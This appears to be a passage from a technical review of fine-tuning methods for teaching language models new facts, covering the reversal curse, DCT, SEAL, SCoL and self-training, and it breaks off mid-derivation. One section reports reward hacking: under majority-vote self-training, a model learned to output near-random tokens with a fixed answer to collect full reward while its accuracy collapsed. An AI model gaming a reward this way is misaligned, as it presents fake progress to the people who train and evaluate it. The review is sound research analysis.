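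In the test, the model had to name Bob's wife. Accuracy reached nearly 50%, compared with zero after training on the forward facts alone. A parent–child version gave a similar result.

The second and third sentences contain almost no information, and no sentence goes from Bob's name to Alice's. The bridge meets Coda-Forno and colleagues' condition that training must make the model predict "Alice", but Alice's name is already in the question. Reversal therefore doesn't strictly require practice at going from B to A.

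The recipe's success depends on the wording and the length of the names, though. When Ma and colleagues replaced the second sentence with the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse. About 60% of the time, it gave Bob as the wife of Bob. The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was close to 100% when one-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10% with three-token names.

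The identity bridge also doesn't show that reversal carries over to facts without added text, because every couple in the test had its own bridging sentences. A developer would still have to add text for each fact, although a simple template could produce it.

### What might explain the disagreement

Leaving out the identity bridge, the tests of new facts under a trained relation compare as follows:

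| Study | Facts trained in both orders | Facts tested | Correct when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, celebrities | 30 of 90 | 60 | 0.0–0.1% |
| Berglund and colleagues, instructions | 1,000 of 1,100 | 100 | below 7% |
| Nwadike and colleagues | half | the other half | 0% |
| Lampinen and colleagues, latent learning | 19,800 of 20,000 | 200 | near 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | 50 of 100 | 50 | 26% |

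The number of reversed examples doesn't explain the difference, since the study with the most examples found almost no carryover. Pretraining can't fully explain it either, because the pretrained models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned failed, as did the two transformers trained from scratch. Short names helped with the identity bridge, but Nwadike and colleagues used single-token entities and still found no carryover.

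The order of training is a more likely explanation. Wu and colleagues had the model memorise all 100 facts before introducing the reversals, whereas the other studies in the table mixed both orders from the start. In a mixed dataset, the model can learn each reversed sentence separately while it is still learning the forward facts, and training doesn't reward it for connecting the two. Once the model has memorised the forward facts well, it may be easier for training to reuse them. The benefit of longer memorisation fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it by training on the same facts with both schedules.

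The meaningless token may also have contributed. All 100 facts shared it, and the model's internal representations of facts came to cluster by relation during memorisation. The second phase could then attach a new meaning to the whole cluster. This worked much better for new wordings than for reversals. Training on 50 facts per relation with a single prompt gave an average accuracy of 76% across five relations when the questions kept the memorised order.

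DCT fine-tunes on seeds and their implications together, so it resembles the studies that found no carryover. Memorising the seeds first and adding the implications afterwards would be an easy change to try. Wu and colleagues found 26% for "mother" facts, which is not far from the 34% that carryover would have to supply to explain DCT's result on parents. But there are so many other possible explanations that the similarity may well be a coincidence.

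Some apparent carryover also comes from associations between facts. Lampinen and colleagues trained their from-scratch model on two versions of the nonsense hierarchy. In the first, similar entities had similar attributes, and the model did fairly well even on held-out reversals with 64 answer options. In the second, the wrong options came from the same branch as the right one, so the model could no longer use resemblance to find the answer, and accuracy fell.

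The same distinction may explain why models generalise so well in other fine-tuning experiments. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a city, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe. After fine-tuning on the labels for some cities, including Paris, a model could often give the right label for a city left out of training, such as Munich. Across 70 relations, success correlated strongly (between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models) with how well a linear classifier could read the original answer from the model's representation of the city or other subject before fine-tuning. The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor.

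In that experiment, each answer applied to at least five subjects, so learning about Paris could teach the model something about Munich. In a strict reversal, each answer fits only one question. Learning whose mother Karen Lawrence is doesn't help a model work out whose mother Mary Davidson is, unless the model learns how to reverse facts in general.

### Why one reversal need not affect another

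Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that the cause is a rigid associative memory, in which a key retrieves a value but the value doesn't retrieve the key. A very simple linear memory illustrates the idea. Let the vector $a_i$ stand for the first entity in fact $i$ and $b_i$ for the second, and suppose that all these vectors have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to one another. A matrix can store the forward facts as

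$$W = \sum_i b_i a_i^\top .$$

Multiplying $W$ by $a_2$ gives approximately $b_2$, because the other terms almost vanish. Multiplying $W$ by $b_2$ gives approximately zero. The matrix still contains the link, and multiplying the transpose by $b_2$ would recover it, since $W^\top b_2 \approx a_2$, but a network computes with $W$ rather than $W^\top$.

Training on the reversal of fact 1 adds the term $a_1 b_1^\top$. The memory now responds to $b_1$ with $a_1$, as intended. Its response to $b_2$ changes by

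$$a_1 (b_1^\top b_2),$$

which is close to zero if the two vectors are nearly at right angles. If they overlap, perhaps because both people are mothers, the response moves towards $a_1$, which is the wrong child. Nothing in the update contains $a_2$. Another 19,800 reversals would add 19,800 such terms, and none of them would link $b_2$ to $a_2$.

Real transformers have many layers and could in principle learn more than this. The sketch shows only that training can easily fit the reversed sentences without the model learning to reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence that even successful models store each fact twice, which suggests that models do fit the sentences this way. The sketch also explains why propose-and-verify reasoning works, since it feeds in one $a_i$ after another and checks whether $b_2$ comes out.

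The theory behind the identity bridge includes a case where the missing link does appear. Ma and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer with fixed, equal attention to the entity and the relation. They proved that after training on forward facts alone, it gives every candidate for the reversed answer the same score. Among the weight matrices that fit the training data, gradient descent in this model tends towards one with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values. A small nuclear norm favours simple, repetitive structure, and with forward facts only, the simplest solution leaves the reversed links uninformative.

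The bridge changes which solution is simplest. Take a single couple, leave out the relation, and let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob and the rows for the outputs Alice and Bob. The forward fact and the two identity statements fix three entries at 1, and the reversed link $x$ is free:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $x$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this matrix is $\sqrt{x^2 - 2x + 5}$. It falls from about 2.24 at $x = 0$ to 2 at $x = 1$, so the preference for simplicity fills in the link from Bob to Alice. Without the identity statements, the two diagonal entries would also be free, and minimizing the norm would leave $x$ at 0.

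With $x = 1$, the input "Bob" supports "Alice" and "Bob" equally, so the relation has to determine the answer. It can do this in the proof because the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", but that is at best roughly true of a real model. This may be why the fine-tuned Llama model was so prone to answer that Bob's wife was Bob.

The effect of weight decay in the Llama experiments also fits the theory. Weight decay is a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters throughout training, and it too favours a small nuclear norm. Reversal accuracy rose from 12% at a weight decay of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30, then fell to 33% at 0.45. An ordinary left-to-right model therefore seems able to reverse facts without reversed text, but so far only with short names, a bridge for every fact and a narrow range of training settings.

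## Multi-step inferences and questions about new passages

Answering a reversed question takes only one fact, but many questions about new information require combining it with other facts. If a developer edits a model to output that Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, its answer about where his sport comes from should also change. Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on such questions using the counterfactual part of MQuAKE.

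### From an edit to a two-step question

A two-step question about the Billups edit could be "In which country did the sport that Chauncey Billups plays originate?" The edit changes the correct answer from the United States to Finland, although it mentions neither country. After ordinary fine-tuning on the edit, the model has to recall from its weights that Billups plays pesäpallo, and then where pesäpallo comes from. Models often fail to combine facts this way even when they can recall each one separately.

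Correlative implications combine the two facts before training. The model might include pesäpallo's Finnish origin among its related facts, then write that the sport Billups plays comes from Finland. The conversion prompt turns this implication into a question, such as "Where does the sport that Chauncey Billups plays come from?", and the model trains on the question and its answer. One of the three worked examples in that prompt is also a two-step question, about the capital of Priyanka Chopra's home country.

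Accuracy on MQuAKE depends heavily on whether the model happens to list the second fact that the benchmark question uses. If it does, the training data contains nearly the same question as the test, and the model only has to recall the answer. If it lists the number of players on a team instead, training does nothing to connect Billups with Finland.

### Accuracy from 10 to 1,000 edits

Akyürek and colleagues made between 10 and 1,000 edits at once to Llama-2-7B and asked three multi-step questions per edit. They compared DCT with two fine-tuning baselines and two other methods, MEMIT and MeLLo. MEMIT directly changes the weights of a few layers so that the model retrieves the new object when given the subject of an edit. MeLLo, from Zhong and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as text outside the model. It prompts the model to split a question into steps and check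 each provisional answer against the stored edits.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard errors over three runs. There was only one run at 1,000 edits.

| Method | 10 edits | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 5.4 | 5.5 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4 ± 2.9 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 3.1 ± 1.2 | 3.6 ± 1.2 | 3.3 |
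| MEMIT | 11.1 ± 2.9 | 11.7 ± 5.1 | 6.0 ± 0.7 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.3 ± 4.4 | 18.3 ± 3.5 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 12.1 ± 0.7 | 11.4 |
| DCT, plain implications | 20.0 ± 6.7 | 20.5 ± 6.1 | 14.0 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 1.9 | 8.1 |
| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7 ± 5.0 | 29.4 ± 6.8 | 25.6 ± 3.8 | 14.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0 ± 6.7 | 35.6 ± 4.8 | 15.6 ± 7.3 | 18.9 ± 2.1 | 15.4 |

Every version of DCT beat plain fine-tuning at every size. Training on extra text from the model doesn't by itself explain the gain, because fine-tuning on free continuations of each edit mostly did worse than fine-tuning on the edits alone. Correlative implications also beat plain ones throughout, which suggests that having the model list related facts first helps.

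The highest score, 41.7%, comes from the smallest test, where ten edits give only 30 questions and each question is worth more than three percentage points. Across the five columns, correlative implications alone average 24.6% and the combination of both kinds of implication averages 23.1%, although Akyürek and colleagues describe the combination as better on average than either kind alone. The combination does lead in the two largest tests, which are more reliable.

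With 1,000 edits, the combination scored 15.4%, compared with 11.4% for MeLLo. With 3,000 questions, chance in the choice of questions would not normally produce a four-point gap, but a single run doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. MeLLo lost much less accuracy as the edits accumulated. DCT with plain implications led MeLLo at 10 edits but trailed it at 1,000. MeLLo's stored sentences can't overwrite one another, whereas DCT change the same parameters for all 1,000 edits and their implications.

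The decline may also be partly due to conflicts between edits, which become more likely as the number of edits grows. Even the best method got more than five in six questions wrong at 1,000 edits.

### Syllogisms

MQuAKE combines new facts with facts from pretraining, so an error may mean that the model never learned the pretraining fact. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this by teaching Gemini 1.5 Flash both premises in nonsense words. In their simplest test, each of 69 training examples stated two relationships among three things, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The test mentioned only yomp and troff, and the model had to give the highest probability to the right conclusion, "All troff are yomp".

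The model chose among six statements, which combined "all", "some" and "no" with the two possible orders of the groups. It had to work out which group contained the other, because a vague association between the two words wasn't enough.

Plain fine-tuning still did better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word patterns can produce the right conclusion for some forms of syllogism. A model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without reasoning about the groups. The same pattern is invalid with "some". For example, "Some pets are cats" and "Some cats are strays" don't together imply "Some pets are strays".

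Giving the model the examples in context worked much better than plain fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning on both the examples and generated inferences worked better still overall. Adding generated inferences had the same advantage over plain fine-tuning on the syllogism questions in the larger nonsense hierarchy.

### Categories with only one known fact

The hardest part of the hierarchy test involved categories for which training included only one fact, the parent category. The test covered everything that followed from that fact. This is like learning only that an eagle is a bird and then having to say that eagles have wings and lay eggs. Putting the documents in context barely helped, and these questions remained difficult with generated inferences too.

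Lampinen and colleagues didn't test why, but one likely reason is that association helps the model very little here. In the other syllogism questions, the documents may also mention some of the category's other properties, which hint at the answer. The documents give no properties for a held-out category, and the wrong options are properties of other things in the hierarchy, so the model has to use the parent category to find the answer.

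The in-context result may have a simpler cause, which is that the prompt lacked the necessary facts. It held only an eighth of the documents, so a parent category mentioned in just one document would be missing seven times out of eight, and the model could not recover it by reasoning.

Generated inferences may be difficult because the model has to write so many of them. The one fact about eagles implies that they have every property of birds, including those that birds inherit from animals. A sentence about wings doesn't teach the model about eggs, so the generated text has to cover each property separately. The local prompt contains only a single sentence, which doesn't mention any of these properties. The global prompt includes them, but the model has to find the relevant ones among 2,200 documents.

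### Paraphrases, implications or questions?

Since coverage matters this much, the form of the generated text might matter too. Park and colleagues compared three forms on *New News*, a dataset of 75 invented but plausible news items about mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and events. Each item has five multiple-choice questions. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x+y)\cdot y$, and one of the questions is to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Most questions include a wrong option that a model would probably choose if it didn't know the news.

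The researchers wrote nearly all of this by hand. When they tried writing it with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, the news tended to be too vague for clear questions, and the questions often revealed their own answers.

They then had Qwen 2.5 models write training text in three ways, with each model learning from its own text in the main experiments:

- For *paraphrases*, the model restated the news item ten times in a row, so that it could see and vary its earlier versions.
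- For *implications*, the model reasoned about what followed from the item.
- For *self-made questions*, the model wrote questions related to the item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt.

Self-made questions worked best. In mathematics and coding, they made the larger models almost as accurate as when the news was in context. With the 14-billion-parameter model, implications also helped considerably, but paraphrases did little, probably because paraphrasing the definition of addiplication never involves applying it. A self-made question can require the addiplication of 2 and 5, and training on the answer teaches the model to do the calculation.

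Fine-tuning had a side effect that Park and colleagues call the *curse of overexposure*. In most runs, while a model was learning to answer from its weights, it became worse at answering when the news was in its prompt. Longer training often reversed this. The cause is unclear, but the effect matters to anyone who hopes to combine fine-tuning with retrieval.

### Contextual shadowing

The order of text within a training example also matters. The models learned almost nothing when each example began with the news item. Park and colleagues call this *contextual shadowing*, and it occurred with all three forms of text and at every model size.

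For example, if the text begins with the definition of addiplication, the model can easily compute that the addiplication of 2 and 5 is 35, so training on that answer changes the weights little. Without the definition, the model gives 35 a low probability, and training has to change the weights to raise it.

Textbooks and scientific papers routinely define a term before using it. If shadowing works the same way in long documents, a model fine-tuned on a whole chapter may learn little from the later examples, even though they show how to apply the definition.

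### Why rewriting sometimes works better

Zweiger and colleagues found a different ranking using passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which the answer to each question is a phrase in the passage. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one text about each passage, was fine-tuned on both the text and the passage, and then answered the questions without seeing the passage.

| Instruction for the generated text | Accuracy (%) |
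|---|---|
| None (passage only) | 33.5 |
| A list of implications | 39.7 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 |
| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4 |
| The passage rewritten as questions and answers | 37.3 |

Self-generated questions worked best in *New News* but came last among the generated texts here. Length is probably part of the reason. The two most successful prompts call for a long list or several complete rewrites, and adding the word "long" to the implication prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points. But asking for a very long list did worse than asking for a long one.

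The tasks also differ. A SQuAD question may ask for any date, name or number in the passage, and a rewrite is likely to include most of these, while a short list of implications leaves many out. A *New News* item is usually a single sentence, so even one paraphrase covers it, and the hard part is using the information. Park and colleagues also generated 1,024 conversations per item for each form of text, so the self-made questions are unlikely to have missed anything important. The amount of detail in a generated text matters much more when there is only one per passage.

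In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) left the original passage out of the training data, so the model had to learn everything from the generated text. The model scored 20.3% when trained on implications and 50.3% when trained on rewrites. This gap fits the explanation that rewrites preserve the passage's details, while implications depend on the passage to supply them. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the experiment used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and a different grader.

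A bad instruction can make a model perform worse than an untrained one. Cheong and colleagues found in the published result files of the earlier experiment that a version with no instruction scored 13.8%, compared with 32.7% for an untrained model.

### Rewarding text that works

Instead of choosing the best prompt by hand, a developer can train the model to write text that it learns well from. Zweiger and colleagues call their method for this SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs. It starts from the same implication prompt, then uses the results of fine-tuning to improve what the model writes:

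1. The model reads a passage and writes five different self-edits, which in the main experiment are lists of implications.
2. A separate copy of the model trains on each self-edit.
3. Each updated copy answers reference questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 compares its answers with the reference answers. The researchers repeat the training and the test three times and average the scores.
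4. The self-edit with the highest score wins. After 50 passages, the original model trains on the 50 winners, so that it becomes more likely to write similar text when it reads a new passage.
5. The updated copies are no longer needed, and the improved model starts again with another 50 passages.

The last two steps are reinforcement learning in a very simple form. Let $C_i$ be a passage, $e_{ij}$ the $j$th self-edit for it, and $r_{ij}$ the reward, which is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. With $N$ passages and $M$ self-edits per passage, training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

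$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(e_{ij}\mid C_i).$$

Every term with a reward of 0 drops out, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the outputs that earned a reward. Zweiger and colleagues first tried two reinforcement learning algorithms that were more elaborate, but found the training unstable.

The formula treats the reward as a fixed number, although it depends on the model. A self-edit that helps the current model may be useless to a later version that already predicts its contents well. Each round therefore uses new self-edits from the current model.

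This takes a lot of compute because every score requires a fine-tuning run. One round needs 750 runs (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repetitions of each), which took about six hours on two H100 processors. The scores are also noisy. A passage in the test set has about five questions, and if the training passages have a similar number, a single answer can change a self-edit's score by 20 points in one run. Some self-edits probably score highest by luck, although averaging over the three repetitions and 50 passages reduces the effect of luck.

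### What the reward adds

Zweiger and colleagues tested the result on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one condition, they updated a fresh copy of the model on each passage. In the other, they updated a single model on all 200 passages together, using five self-edits per passage.

| Training text | One passage at a time (%) | 200 passages together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7 | 32.7 |
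| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. For single passages, two rounds of SEAL raised accuracy after training on the model's own implications by 7.3 points, to about the level reached with GPT-4.1's implications. SEAL's 0.7-point lead is too small to show that it is better with 974 questions, but roughly matching GPT-4.1 is still a good result for a model with 7 billion parameters.

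When the model learned all the passages together, SEAL's advantage over untrained implications shrank to 2.8 points, perhaps because five lists per passage already included many of the details that a single list missed. GPT-4.1's text also fell behind the smaller model's own untrained implications, which suggests that the best text for one passage isn't necessarily the best for many.

A better prompt can replace much of the reward training. In the example Zweiger and colleagues give, the self-edits became longer and more detailed with each round. But asking for a long list gave 49.3% accuracy without reward training, compared with 47.0% for the standard prompt after two rounds of reward training.

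Reward training still improved scores for the better prompts. Scores for rewrites rose from 49.4% to 55.6%, and self-made questions had the largest gain, from 37.3% to 48.7%. Zweiger and colleagues report gains of roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but the long implication list gained only 2.5 points after two rounds.

To achieve these gains, SEAL needs questions and correct answers for the passages used in reward training, whereas DCT needs no labels. After this training, the model can write better self-edits for new passages that have no questions. But it may have partly learned what SQuAD's question writers tend to ask about, which would also help on the test passages because they came from the same dataset.

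The reward also doesn't measure whether the generated statements are true. A self-edit can contain a false implication and still be rewarded if the error doesn't affect the answers to any of the reference questions. DCT's double-check addresses truth more directly, but it had little success in the small annotated sample.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is in its prompt. This would remove the need for human answers, but the reward would depend on how well the model reads the passage and whether its questions cover important points.

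### Forgetting over successive updates

A model in continual use would have to learn new passages without forgetting old ones. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by updating one model on a short sequence of passages, one at a time, and retesting it on all the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse completely. SEAL's reward doesn't penalize this forgetting, because it depends only on the passage the model has just learned.

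The problem is severe over a longer sequence of updates. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) applied SEAL's update procedure to 100 passages in a row. Immediately after each update, the model correctly answered 13.7% of the questions about the new passage. At the end of the sequence, it correctly answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% before any updates, so the training had removed nearly all of its original ability to answer them.

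The paper's own method, SCoL, doesn't change the training text, which is a set of implications that a SEAL-trained model wrote beforehand. The model instead learns to choose *where* to store them. It reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers, and the update changes only those. During training, the system tries ten such choices and keeps the one with the highest reward. For passage $t$, the reward is

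$$A_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left(b_s - A_s\right),$$

where $A_t$ is the accuracy on the new passage, $A_s$ the current accuracy on an earlier passage $s$, and $b_s$ the accuracy on that passage just after the model first learned it. The sum measures forgetting, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

| Method, over 100 passages | Accuracy just after each update (%) | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end (%) |
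|---|---|---|
| SEAL's procedure, repeated | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL without the forgetting term | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.8 | 20.1 |
| SCoL | 35.4 | 20.5 |

Always updating the last ten layers preserved almost as much knowledge of earlier passages as SCoL did. SCoL's learned choice of layers mainly helped the model learn new passages. Even with SCoL, the model scored 20.5% on questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.2% before any updates, so on average the updates made its answers about those passages worse.

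Training on all 100 passages together also left the model's score slightly below where it started, at 26.5%. This conflicts with the 200-passage experiment of Zweiger and colleagues, in which joint training clearly helped. The two experiments used different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, different training settings and different graders, and any of these could explain the conflict. The low scores in the long sequence may therefore be partly due to the settings as well as to forgetting.

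### Letting the model choose its own instructions

Cheong and colleagues changed another part of SEAL by having the model write its own instruction for turning a passage into training text, in place of the human-written prompt. The model also wrote settings such as the learning rate. It then followed the instruction for each passage, and reward training reinforced both the best instructions and the best texts.

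In one version, the model had no record of earlier attempts. It settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes, and its accuracy stayed between 26% and 29%. In the other version, the prompt included the two best and two worst instructions so far, starting with four from the SEAL experiments. Accuracy began at 4.4% because the model chose a learning rate that was much too high. It peaked at 45.1% after two rounds, then fell to 36.5%. The plain "rewrite" instruction gave 50.3% accuracy without any reward training.

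At its peak, the model produced an instruction to write paraphrases in several formats and then list implications. This combined the two successful examples in its prompt, so the model hadn't discovered much. The instructions also became nearly identical within a few rounds, because training on a few successful instructions makes similar ones more likely. The examples in the prompt further biased the search towards what people had already tried. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such a search probably needs an explicit reward for novelty. The search also depends on the same reference answers as SEAL.

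*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (SCoL) includes a reward that doesn't require reference answers. The reward rises when an update makes the new text more probable and falls when it makes earlier texts less probable. The researchers tested this on long documents, which the model learned in segments of 2,048 tokens before answering a question about the whole. On 40 documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, SCoL scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% when the model had the full document in its prompt and 36.5% after ordinary sequential updates. On 20 documents of up to twice that length, SCoL scored 37.0%, compared with 23.0% after ordinary updates.

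The lead over reading the full document is less than two questions out of 40. The lead over ordinary updates on the longer documents is larger, at 14 points, but was measured on only 20 questions. A reward based on the probability of the text can also help a model choose which layers to update, but it does not directly reward learning what the text implies. Next-token training on a passage directly makes its wording more probable, yet on SQuAD it raised accuracy on questions about the passage by less than one point.

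## Whether the model's own mistakes accumulate

DCT fine-tunes a model on statements that only the model has checked, so some of the training text will be false. One false statement among several hundred probably does little harm by itself, but the model may later rely on it when generating or judging other statements, which can lead to more mistakes.

### Where the errors come from

False statements can enter the training data in four ways. The simplest is an *invalid deduction*, such as concluding from "Orange is a fruit" that an orange is an apple. The double-check is meant to catch these.

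The model may also reason correctly from false background knowledge. Suppose it gets the edit that Chauncey Billups plays pesäpallo, and it wrongly believes that the game comes from Sweden. It will conclude that Billups's sport comes from Sweden. The double-check handles this case badly. A strict judge would reject every statement that needs a fact from outside the seed, including the correct statement that Billups's sport comes from Finland, even though correlative implications are supposed to supply such statements. If the judge is lenient, it would fill in the missing fact from the same mistaken memory.

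A *plausible guess*, such as Billups's birth in Finland, fits the seed without following from it, so a strict double-check should reject it.

Finally, the model can generate implications that agree with a *false seed*, as in the Great Wall and Moon example. Only information from outside the model would then reveal the error.

| Origin of the error | Double-check | Consistency evaluation, seed may be rejected | Consistency evaluation, seed fixed as true |
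|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid deduction | Can catch it | Sometimes, if the model finds the conclusion improbable | Can't catch it |
| False background knowledge | Only by rejecting correct uses of background knowledge too | Unlikely, since the model holds the false belief | Can't catch it |
| Plausible guess | Can catch it | Sometimes, if the model knows better | Can't catch it |
| False seed with agreeing implications | Can't catch it | Can't catch it | Doesn't arise if the source is right |

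A trusted source therefore removes the last kind of error, but it also leaves the double-check as the only defence against the others.

### A guarantee for some questions

Akyürek and colleagues prove that training on generated text can make a model more accurate even when some of the text is wrong. Their Proposition 1 covers a simplified question-answering version of DCT, in which the model generates one implication per seed and is trained to convergence on an unlimited supply of seeds, without consistency evaluation.

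Let $q$ be a question, $a^*$ its correct answer, and $p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)$ the probability that the model answers correctly before training. Let $q_0$ be a seed question and $a_0^*$ its correct answer. The proposition needs two assumptions. The first is that seeds are usually right. Whichever seed question led the model to generate $q$, the seed's answer was correct with at least some probability $p^*$:

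$$p(a_0^* \mid q, q_0) \ge p^*.$$

The second is that a correct seed in the prompt helps enough. Averaged over the seed questions that could have led to $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_0 \mid q}\; p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q, q_0, a_0^*) \;\ge\; \frac{p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)}{p^*}.$$

The conclusion is that $p_{\mathrm{DCT}}(a^* \mid q) > p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)$, so the model becomes more likely to answer $q$ correctly.

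The proof starts from what training to convergence does. The model ends up answering $q$ alone as it answered on average when it had a seed in its prompt:

$$p_{\mathrm{DCT}}(a^* \mid q) = \sum_{q_0, a_0} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q, q_0, a_0)\, p(a_0 \mid q, q_0)\, p(q_0 \mid q).$$

No term in this sum is negative, so dropping the terms with a wrong seed answer cannot increase the total. By the first assumption, the remaining sum is at least $p^*$ times the average in the second assumption. That product is at least $p^* \cdot p_{\mathrm{LM}}(a^* \mid q)/p^*$, which is the original accuracy. This proves "at least as accurate" rather than "more accurate". The stronger claim needs a further condition, for instance that the model sometimes answers correctly even after a wrong seed.

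Suppose seeds are right 80% of the time and the model answers a question correctly 50% of the time. For the guarantee to apply, a correct seed must raise the model's accuracy on that question to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the model already answers correctly 85% of the time, the required accuracy is 106%, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore never covers a question that the model answers correctly more often than its seeds are right.

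Accuracy on such a question can still go up. If $c$ is the model's accuracy after a correct seed and $w$ its accuracy after a wrong one, the simplified DCT leaves it with

$$0.8\,c + 0.2\,w.$$

For the question at 85%, values of 95% and 60% would give 88%, a small gain, while values of 90% and 40% would give 80%, a loss. Wrong seeds are most dangerous on questions the model already answers well, because correct seeds can add little there.

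The proposition doesn't cover questions that fail its conditions, so average accuracy over all questions could fall even if the proposition holds. It also can't explain the benefit of consistency evaluation in the fact-checking experiments, because the proof leaves that step out. It covers only a single round, and since that round changes the model, both assumptions would have to hold again for the new model. If seeds stay right 80% of the time, the requirement also gets harder to meet as the model improves. When the model is 70% accurate, a correct seed must raise its accuracy to 87.5%, and when it is 80% accurate, a correct seed must raise it to 100%. The guarantee could continue to hold over further rounds only if the seeds also became more accurate.

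### Longer chains of implications

Akyürek and colleagues tested DCT on one layer of implications. Drawing further implications from the first ones would reach more distant consequences, but every step adds a chance of error. In their annotated sample, 82% of the statements that passed the double-check were valid. If that held at every step and errors were independent, the share of conclusions with no invalid step behind them would be

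$$0.82^2 \approx 67\%$$

after two steps and $0.82^3 \approx 55\%$ after three. Without the double-check, the 74% validity of the unfiltered statements gives 55% after two steps and 41% after three.

This is only an illustration. The 82% comes from 33 statements, some of them contradictions, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 66% to 91%, and the three-step share anywhere from under 30% to about 75%. An invalid step can also lead to a true conclusion by luck, so the share of true statements may be higher than the share of valid chains. Errors are also probably not independent, since a model that confuses "some" with "all" once is likely to do it again.

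Repeating DCT can create long chains of implications even if each round has only one layer. When a model writes its own seeds, a seed in the second round may be an implication that it learned in the first. Akyürek and colleagues warn that DCT could perpetuate hallucinations in some domains without their evaluations detecting it. They ran only one round, so their tests would not show errors accumulating across rounds.

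### Training on another model's text

Both the quality of the generated text and the model that learns from it matter. Park and colleagues separated these effects by having six Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes write questions and answers about the news items. They trained each model on the text from every model, which gave 36 combinations, and averaged the scores on mathematics and coding.

Both the model that wrote the text and the model that learned from it had to be good enough, so the successful combinations formed a rectangle in the grid. A better model on one side did not gradually make up for a worse one on the other. But some strong models that trained on a weak model's text did better than the weak model itself, so a model doesn't necessarily inherit every limitation of the text it learns from.

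In DCT the same model writes the training data and learns from it, so only the diagonal of this grid applies, where a weak model has no stronger partner. The experiment covers just one round. It also doesn't show how much of the weak models' trouble came from false answers, because dull or repetitive questions might have produced the same pattern.

### When repeated self-training collapses

The best evidence on repeated self-training comes from mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times. Without an answer key, they treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that agreed with it, then repeated the process with the updated model.

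When the model was trained this way on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did in training with correct answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly twice its starting level, then collapsed while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. When every attempt gives the same answer, they all agree with the majority and earn the full reward.

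Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. A small labelled test set, made from 1% of DAPO, was enough for them to judge when to stop training. Training only on the third of problems where the model's attempts agreed most often kept it stable for three passes through the data, without any labels. The remedy most relevant to DCT was to compute the majority answers once, from the original model, and leave them unchanged during training. Accuracy then stayed stable and reached about the same level.

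A single round of DCT resembles this stable version because the model judges its statements before fine-tuning and the labels then stay fixed. Mistakes could accumulate if DCT were repeated with each updated model as the judge for the next round.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that a model can compute for itself, some based on agreement between its attempts and others on its confidence. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved at first under all five, then got worse. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made the answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty made them repetitive. Even with the most stable settings the researchers could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

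Their explanation is that such rewards mostly strengthen what the model already prefers. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new share would be

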